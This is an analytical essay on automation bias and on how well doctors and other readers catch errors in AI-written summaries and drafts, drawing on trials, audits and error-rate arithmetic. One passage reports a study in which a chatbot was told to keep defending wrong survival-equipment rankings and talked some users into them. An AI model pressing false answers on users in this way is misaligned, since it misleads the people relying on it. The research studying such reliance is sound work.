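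Some other errors should be easier to catch in a summary, because anyone who finds the right passage in the source can see that a date or a dose doesn't match, while recognizing outdated vaccination advice takes current medical knowledge. The two-thirds figure shows that qualified people can miss serious errors even in short texts within their own field, but because of this difference it isn't a miss rate for summaries.

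Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, far more than the 1% or 2% in the search experiments, so rarity probably explains little of the result. The researchers suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were sound. That may have happened, but the physicians had little time to become complacent over 18 messages, and they may already have trusted such tools.

Despite the errors they had missed, 90% of them said afterwards that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that the drafts were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. A hospital that surveyed its doctors about such a tool could get similarly favourable answers while most of the errors went out to patients.

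Doctors may take more care with real patients than they did in the simulation, or less if they are busier. Every message came with a draft reply, so the study can't show how many of the physicians would have missed the signs of ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves.

### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, tested whether people who know about AI errors still accept them. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged, and the other received them with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

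| | Recommendations unchanged | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Cases with the right leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the two groups' reasoning scores differed by an average of 14 percentage points across six cases. Both groups received sound advice in three of those cases. If the errors affected scores only in the other three, those scores fell by about 28 percentage points.

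The advice was optional, and about 70% of the participants consulted it, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician. The training clearly didn't fully protect the physicians from faulty advice. It may have helped, but the trial can't show whether it did because it had no untrained group. It also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians with partly faulty advice did worse than they would have alone.

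The trial covered only diagnosis. A physician shown a wrong diagnosis has to weigh competing explanations of the symptoms, and a confident suggestion can make the right one harder to think of. Checking a summary mostly means looking things up. A trained doctor who looks will usually find the answer, so the greater danger may be that the doctor never looks. The course might make doctors more likely to look, but the trial didn't test that.

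### Passages, links and explanations

If looking things up is the obstacle, software could make it easier, and some summary tools already link each statement to the note it came from. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three kinds of help for people judging whether AI-generated answers were right: the original PDF, passages retrieved from it, and an explanation written by a language model.

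The AI explanation led people to miss more errors. Participants did not report trusting the explanation more than the PDF or the passages, but they did report more trust in the AI that had produced the answers. The study's explanation, drawn from earlier research on automation, is that help with finding information tends to improve people's performance, whereas a system that also recommends a decision makes it harder for them to notice when the system is wrong.

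Even help with finding information may be less useful for checking summaries. When the answer was a list or a summary, people given the passages or the explanation judged it less accurately than people given the PDF, though the differences weren't statistically significant. This is probably because a summary draws on many parts of a document, and a few retrieved passages don't show what lies between them. A reader can follow a link and quickly find that an email from Ms Okafor was invented, but if the summary leaves out Mr Hale's evidence, it has no sentence about that evidence to link.

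*The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people using chatbots to search for information and found that 87% used at least one fact-checking tool during the experiment. But participants who trusted chatbots highly were reluctant to open outside sources and readily asked the chatbot to verify its own answers. A warm conversational style made people more inclined to trust the chatbot when they were uncertain.

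Liu and colleagues also asked participants to rank survival equipment with help from the chatbot, which the researchers had told to persist with its errors. Some participants doubted its ranking and argued with it, and one said that "it convinced me". A chatbot without that instruction might have backed down, but one that backs down whenever a user objects is no more reliable as a check, because it may abandon a correct answer too.

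### What people do in practice

Doctors in ordinary practice seem more sceptical of drafted replies than those in the simulation were. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used only 19.4% of the drafts, although use rose from 12% to 20% as the prompts improved. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that, in real pilots, few clinicians used the drafts and nearly all drafts needed editing before being sent.

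These figures offer some reassurance that clinicians don't simply send whatever the software writes, but they don't measure how often clinicians catch errors. A doctor may discard an accurate draft because it is too long or doesn't sound like them, and according to the review, the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. The doctors who use the drafts may also be those who trust them most. And as the planted errors showed, a doctor can edit a draft without correcting its most serious mistake.

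Editing logs are an unreliable measure of how carefully people check AI drafts. If doctors change less and less of an AI scribe's notes over several months, the scribe may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped reading closely. The lighter editing of AI hospital summaries at NYU Langone had the same two possible explanations. A hospital could tell them apart by comparing a sample of signed notes with recordings, or by planting errors in test notes. The planted errors would need to be realistic, because removing obvious ones, as Summit County's deputies had to do in police reports, showed only that a deputy had looked at the draft.

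Doctors also have more reason to scrutinize a reply than a summary, because the reply goes to a patient in their name and they already have a view of what it should say. A clinician who opens a chart summary for an unfamiliar patient has no such view to compare it with, and usually doesn't need to edit it. Most people who read summaries of news or reports don't edit them either, so there are no edits to count.

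Research that the BBC released alongside the 18-country test of chatbots found that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, trust AI to produce accurate summaries. But trust only roughly predicts checking. In *The Decision to Verify*, about a quarter of participants said they trusted or distrusted chatbots by default, and they behaved accordingly. Reliance was harder to infer for most of the others, because even people with little trust let the chatbot influence how they checked.

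### Whether a supplied document lowers people's guard

If people check AI summaries less carefully than answers a chatbot gives without a document, they lose part of the safety gained by supplying one. Related evidence suggests, but does not directly show, that people do check summaries less carefully. Liu and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing this, because the same 77 people also planned a trip to Copenhagen with a chatbot that had no supplied document and gave 20 pieces of false information. In both tasks, the researchers measured the share of planted errors that reached the final answer.

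The two shares are not comparable, however. A traveller who visits four attractions leaves out most of the chatbot's suggestions, including many false ones, without anyone noticing the errors. A short summary can lose errors in the same way. Checking the trip also required a web search, while checking the summary required only the article. The difference between the tasks could therefore reflect how much people included or how easily they could check, even if they were equally vigilant in both.

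One reason to expect people to check these summaries less carefully is the advice they receive. Court bodies class some summaries as low or minimal risk, and their risk scheme prescribes lighter oversight for such uses. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) gives researchers similar advice. It tells students to verify every reference that a model generates, but considers checking 25% of the results sufficient for most purposes when a platform extracts information directly from a supplied paper.

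The course holds that extraction from a supplied paper produces far fewer factual errors, which is sensible as far as error rates go. Checking a sample can also show whether a tool is generally reliable, but it leaves most individual errors in place. Someone who checks a quarter of the extracted facts perfectly will find, on average, a quarter of the wrong ones, unless the first mistakes prompt a fuller check.

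Psychological findings also support the inference that people are less vigilant with these summaries. People monitor tools less closely when the tools seem reliable, check less when a task feels simple, and miss more of what they seldom see. A summary of a supplied document seems reliable and simple, and if supplying the document does reduce errors, readers will also see fewer of them. Each finding comes from a different task, so together they make lower vigilance plausible but don't show how large the effect is.

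There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A reader who has the document open can check a sentence in seconds, while checking an answer the AI gave from memory may mean searching for a source that doesn't exist. Some people are also wary of summaries in particular. One participant in *VizCopilot* said, "I just don't trust a summary," and wanted the chatbot to point to the right file instead.

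In a direct test, researchers would give two groups the same text with planted errors and the same document to check it against. They would tell one group that the model had summarized the document and the other that it had written the text from memory. If the first group found fewer errors, the label alone would have made them check less carefully.

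## Error rates and checking taken together

How many errors do harm depends on how many the model makes and how many the reader catches. The undetected error rate, the share of summaries that still contain an error after the user has checked them, combines the two:

undetected error rate = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The total harm also depends on how many summaries people use and how much damage each remaining error does:

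expected harm = number of summaries × undetected error rate × average harm per undetected error

The table uses invented figures to compare answers from memory with summaries of supplied documents.

| | Answers from memory | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With an error | 200 | 50 |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 40% |
| Still wrong after checking | 20 | 30 |

The model makes a quarter as many errors when it has the document, but more of them get through because readers are less careful.

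### The break-even point

In this example, summaries leave fewer errors only if readers catch more than 60% of them. At exactly 60%, 20 of the 50 errors remain, the same number as for answers from memory. The general rule is:

break-even detection rate = 1 − (error rate from memory ÷ error rate of summaries) × (1 − detection rate from memory)

Here that is 1 − 4 × 0.1, or 0.6. The model makes a quarter as many errors in summaries, so readers can miss four times as large a share of them (40% instead of 10%) before the advantage disappears.

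The result depends heavily on how well people check answers the AI gives from memory. If they caught only 75% of the errors in those answers, 50 would remain, and summaries would do no worse even if nobody checked them.

The comparison can also reverse depending on how much harm each error does and how many summaries people request. If an error from memory does twice as much harm as an error in a summary, the 20 remaining errors from memory do more harm than the 30 in summaries. But if people request 2,000 summaries instead of 1,000 because they hear that summaries are low risk, 60 faulty summaries get through.

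The formula assumes each faulty summary has one error. If a summary has k errors and the reader independently has a chance d of catching each one, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − d^k. A reader who catches 40% of errors would miss at least one in 84% of summaries with two errors, compared with 60% of summaries with one.

### When errors become rarer

Suppose a better model reduces the number of faulty summaries from 50 to 10 in every 1,000. Readers now see fewer mistakes, and the share of faulty summaries they catch falls from 40% to 20%. The number that get through drops from 30 to 8, a fall of 73%, compared with an 80% fall in the number of faulty summaries the model produces.

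Fleck and Mitroff's search experiment shows the same pattern. At the miss rates of participants who couldn't correct their answers, people searching 1,000 images would miss 50 tools if half the images contained one, and about six if only 2% did. Misses would fall only about eightfold when tools became 25 times rarer.

A better model could even let more errors through if readers checked much less carefully. But if 30 errors in 1,000 summaries were getting through before, a model that makes fewer than 30 is an improvement even if everyone stops checking. A better model is therefore certain to help if it removes a larger share of errors than readers had been catching. The risk is greater when readers had been catching 90% of errors than when they had been catching 40%. Supplying a document can backfire in the first example because it removes 75% of the errors, but readers had been catching 90%.

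### Ranges from the medical evidence

The table uses three error rates for AI scribes' notes: 6.2%, found by one vendor's unaided clinicians; 31.3%, found by Fox and colleagues under their strict standard; and 96.5%, which they found in a sample under a looser standard. Detection rates are much scarcer, so the table combines these error rates with the third of planted errors that physicians caught in replies to patients, and with two figures that are more optimistic. It assumes one error per faulty note.

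| Faulty notes per 100 | Remaining if doctors catch a third | Remaining if they catch 60% | Remaining if they catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 31.3 | 20.9 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| 96.5 | 64.3 | 38.6 | 9.7 |

A doctor who signs 20 notes a day would sign about four faulty ones a day using the figures in the middle of the first column, and one every eight working days in the most favourable case. The top row is probably too low, because the formula should use the number of errors present, and the clinicians whose review produced the 6.2% figure could have missed some, just as the signing doctor can.

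The middle row is slightly too low for a different reason. Some notes contain more than one error, and a note stays faulty unless doctors catch them all. Fox and colleagues estimate that their 177 faulty notes contained about 265 distinct errors, an average of 1.5 each. If half the faulty notes had one error and half had two, doctors who caught a third of the errors would leave about 24 faulty notes in every 100, not 21.

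These ranges are too wide to give a single undetected error rate. But even at the lowest error rate, doctors would need to catch at least 84% of errors for a clinic to have fewer than one note in 100 with an undetected error. At the middle rate, they would need to catch about 97%. Physicians in the experiment caught only a third.

The GPT-4 notes that Asgari and colleagues checked had about 64 major omissions and 19 major hallucinations per 100 notes. Even if doctors caught none of the hallucinations, they would have to catch more than 70% of the omissions for fewer omissions than hallucinations to remain.

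The evidence can't show whether these notes are safer than answers from memory, because no study supplies the other half of the comparison.

### A human summary, or no summary

A fairer comparison may be with a summary written by a person. Usually nobody else checks a physician's own note before it enters the record, whereas a physician is supposed to check an AI draft. On Palm and colleagues' figures of 31% for AI notes and 20% for physicians' own, the AI notes therefore end up with fewer hallucinations if the doctor catches more than about 35% of them:

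1 − 20 ÷ 31 = 0.35

A doctor who catches a third would leave about 21 faulty notes in every 100, almost the same as the 20 without AI. The match is partly luck, because both error rates come from one vendor's study and the detection rate comes from replies, not notes. But it shows that an AI draft with more errors than a human note can become an equally good record if the doctor checks it, though it will be worse if left unchecked.

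A count of faulty notes also doesn't show what kinds of error they contain. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* compared consent documents for targeted drug therapies written by AI and by physicians. The AI versions covered more of the required topics but sometimes stated a medically plausible inference as a fact about the patient. The physicians' versions more often said too little about the patient's own risks, earlier diagnoses or other treatments. Small and colleagues found a similar trade-off in hospital summaries. Which version is safer depends on whether a false statement or a missing one would do the patient more harm.

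Whether a summary helps depends on what the reader would do without it. A judge who would otherwise read the whole brief can only lose accuracy by relying on a summary. But a doctor with five minutes and a record of 200 notes might otherwise read only the latest two. Suppose those two notes contain four of the ten facts the doctor needs, while a summary gets seven right and an eighth wrong. The summary is clearly better than the two notes if the error is the date of an old operation, but a false drug allergy might delay the right treatment.

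### Reducing the number of errors

Most AI summaries are abstractive, meaning the model writes new sentences. An extractive summary copies passages from the source, which avoids the errors that rewording introduces. The University of Calgary's *Using AI for Summary Reviews* (2025) suggests requesting an extractive summary by telling the model to use only the supplied text and not to paraphrase, but warns that the result can still be inaccurate.

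A chatbot that receives this instruction still generates its answer one token at a time, so it can alter a quotation, as Perplexity did when it changed "funny" to "loving". A program that copies whole sentences from the source can't do this. But an exact quotation can still mislead if it leaves out a condition, as when "The landlord must pay £600" is taken from a judgment that continues "unless the repairs are complete by 1 May".

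Another approach is to have the model quote the relevant passages before summarizing them. This puts the exact words close to the summary in the model's context, which might make the model more likely to follow them. It also makes checking easier, because ordinary software can instantly confirm that a quotation appears in the source.

There seems to be no published trial that measures how many errors a model avoids by quoting passages before summarizing them. In a related experiment, Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 break a transcript into short facts before writing the note, and the notes became worse. Those facts were reworded rather than quoted, so the result may not apply to quoting. But the summary will still omit any passage that the model fails to quote.

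Letting the model write "not stated" gives it an alternative to inventing something, though the models in Belem and colleagues' test often didn't use it. One of the best prompts in the study by Asgari and colleagues included a similar instruction, but it also included several others, so we can't tell from the study how much this one helped.

"Not stated" can also be wrong, as when a summary reads "Allergies: not stated" but page 40 of the record lists a penicillin allergy. A doctor can still catch this error more easily than if the summary didn't mention allergies, because the entry gives the doctor a specific thing to look for.

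### Links to the source

Linking each statement to the passage behind it should make errors easier to find. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested this with AI summaries of medical notes, written for patients. The summary appeared beside the note, and pointing at a phrase highlighted the matching passage. The analysis covered 20 people, most from a hospital's patient and family advisory council. Each answered four questions about summaries containing real GPT-4 hallucinations, two with the links and two without.

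| | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summary with a hallucination | 70% | 12.5% |
| Average time, summary with a hallucination | 1.8 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Correct answers, summary verified by experts | 90% | 75% |

The difference in accuracy for the verified summaries could be due to chance, but the difference for the faulty ones is far too large to be. People without the links were about as confident in their answers as people who had them, even though most of the answers given without links were wrong.

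The questions directed people to the part of the summary that contained the error, so the trial is good evidence that links help readers notice an error once they have a reason to look, but it doesn't show how often they would look without being asked. The notes were only about 300 words long. A link into a hospital record might lead to one of several conflicting notes.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how often people check. In the study, 303 people asked a chatbot any questions they liked and rated how much they trusted the answers. The answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were random links taken from other people's questions.

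People trusted answers with citations more, and the researchers report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Participants checked the citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8%. The answers were at most three sentences long and participants had nothing at stake, so a lawyer preparing a case would presumably check more often. The experiment didn't measure whether people caught errors.

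Together, the two studies suggest that links can help readers catch errors, but that they do little in everyday use because readers seldom follow them. If readers followed the links for 10% of statements and noticed 70% of the errors there, they would catch only 7% of all errors, compared with 70% if they followed every link. These rates come from different tasks, so the calculation is only an illustration.

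Other studies are more encouraging. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that providing sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones, so links don't only increase trust. But none of these studies measured how many errors professionals catch in summaries during ordinary work, with and without links.

Links from a summary to its source can also be wrong. When experts checked 159 of the links in *Traceable Text*, 129 were completely correct, 18 differed slightly in meaning and 12 were wrong. The model had created the links after writing the summary, so they didn't show which passages it had used. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make a reader overestimate how accurate a statement is.

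Links can help readers catch omissions only if they also run from the source to the summary. In the same system, holding down a key highlights every passage of the note that the summary covers, so a reader can see what it left out. The trial didn't test this feature separately.

*CARE* (2026) tested a tool that flags content a medical summary may have omitted. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the study, did 75 reviews. Without the flags, they identified 50.4% of the important missing content. With the flags, the figure rose to 79.0%, but this includes content that the tool displayed, whether or not the clinician acted on it. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose by only 9.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

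### Automated checking

Software can check every statement in a summary, which few readers will do. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits a hospital summary into separate statements and searches the patient's record for up to 50 relevant facts for each one. An AI judge then decides whether the record supports the statement, fails to support it or doesn't address it.

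To test the system, 25 clinicians labelled more than 13,000 statements from AI and human summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, with three clinicians judging each statement. Fox and colleagues report in the final version of the study that the system's best configuration agreed with the clinicians' combined verdict on 93.2% of statements. In the earlier version, individual clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5%.

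Those figures are weaker evidence that a checker catches errors than they seem. If the record supports 90% of the statements, a checker that approves everything will agree with the clinicians 90% of the time and catch no errors. A more useful measure is how often the checker agrees with the clinicians about unsupported statements, but the clinicians' agreement with each other was only 31% to 34% on statements that at least one of them had marked as unsupported.

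Agreement this low is about what you would expect if one clinician typically objected and the other two didn't, since only one of the three pairs would then agree. It is partly a result of leaving out the statements that everyone accepted. But it also means that the combined verdict often overrules a clinician who saw a problem, and the checker is scored as correct for matching the majority.

*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* used a panel of five models to check summaries of cancer research. The panel agreed with experts most closely (0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) when it accepted a statement only if four of the five models did. Using more models also reduced the share of claims that the panel accepted but experts considered hallucinations.

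VeriFact treats the record as true, so it would approve a false aspirin allergy if an earlier note contained it. It also can't detect omissions, so a hospital would need a separate check that lists the important facts and looks for each one in the summary. When Fox and colleagues ran such a check on real scribe notes with verified omissions, it identified the right missing fact in about three quarters of the notes it flagged.

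The checker may also flag a true statement when a doctor adds something the patient said at the bedside that isn't in the record yet. Chung and colleagues estimate that agreement on small factual claims could fall from 88.8% towards 79.2% as doctors add such information to a draft. The test records came from a single hospital and mainly covered intensive care, according to the study's data release, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026).

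How much a software checker helps also depends on whether readers keep checking for themselves. For example, if the software catches 60% of errors and a doctor catches a third of the rest, about 27% remain, compared with 67% if the doctor works alone. If the doctor stops checking because the software has already done it, 40% remain, which is still better than the doctor alone. But if the software caught only 20% and the doctor stopped checking, 80% would remain, which is worse than the doctor alone.

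### Planted errors and audits

A hospital or law firm can measure how often its staff catch errors by planting some in summaries, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If staff catch seven of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%.

The detection rate also makes ordinary corrections more informative:

faulty summaries ≈ summaries in which staff corrected an error ÷ detection rate

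If doctors correct errors in ten of every 100 drafts, and the same doctors catch a third of the errors planted to test them, then about 30 of the 100 drafts probably had errors, and about 20 still do. This estimate is right only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones.

An audit measures the rate of undetected errors directly by comparing a random sample of signed notes or summaries with their sources. If an audit finds no errors in 100 notes, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Auditors also miss errors, so they need testing too.

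The scribe study by Fox and colleagues offers models for both kinds of test, although it tested scribes and not the doctors who sign notes. Consultations with planted details, like those the researchers wrote, could test how well doctors check notes. An audit team could mix sound and faulty notes, much as the researchers mixed accepted and rejected errors, to see whether its auditors flag every note.

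Audit results can also go out of date without anyone noticing. The researchers had no version number for any of the three scribes, so a clinic might not know its product had changed since the last audit. Repeating a small audit every few months would reveal changes that a single large audit could not.

### What checking costs

Checking uses up some of the time that a summary saves:

time saved = time to read the source − time to read the summary − time to check it

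Thorough checking can easily take more time than the summary saves. In the *Traceable Text* study, experts took 10 to 25 minutes to check and correct each summary and its links, although the notes were short enough to read in a couple of minutes. Clinicians in the *VeriFact* study spent 1,618 hours labeling, about two and a half minutes per judgment. At that pace, checking a typical AI summary from the study would take about 20 minutes if each of its eight sentences were checked as a whole, or more than an hour if each of its 28 claims were checked separately.

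The review *Artificial Authority* describes an AI judge that took 22 seconds to rate a clinical summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. Its scores agreed closely with the physicians' (0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the scores measured overall quality, which is quicker to judge than whether every statement is true.

The Dartmouth study *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, presented July 2026) estimated how much a clinician would have to add and delete to turn an AI reply to a patient's message into a clinician's reply. The best AI drafts would reduce this editing by about 25%, and using another clinician's reply as the draft would reduce it by 24%. Much of the editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians rather than mistakes by the model.

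Some of the differences matter. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would writing a reply. The study didn't measure time, but the researchers plan to do that next. Its estimate of the editing needed gives additions and deletions equal weight, though deleting a sentence is usually quicker than writing one. Doctors might also be happy to send a good reply that differs from their own. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when doctors have to edit less than 30% of the content. By the study's measure, even the best drafts would leave about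 75% of the editing to do.

The study also leaves out the main work of checking a summary. A doctor can see at a glance that a reply is too long or asks the wrong question, but has to open the record to find out whether a summary is right. That takes just as long when the summary is perfect and needs no editing. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) found this problem in a small pilot, where three physicians rated AI-drafted reports on 24 cases about as good as their own but reported no significant time savings because they still had to verify everything.

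People who can't check everything can choose the statements where checking would prevent the most expected harm. That is the chance that the statement is wrong, times the chance that the reader would notice, times the harm the error would do. In the scribe study, the largest group of failures concerned allergies and medication, where mistakes can also be dangerous. A doctor with two minutes could therefore confirm the allergies and medication with the patient, who can also mention an allergy missing from both the note and the record.
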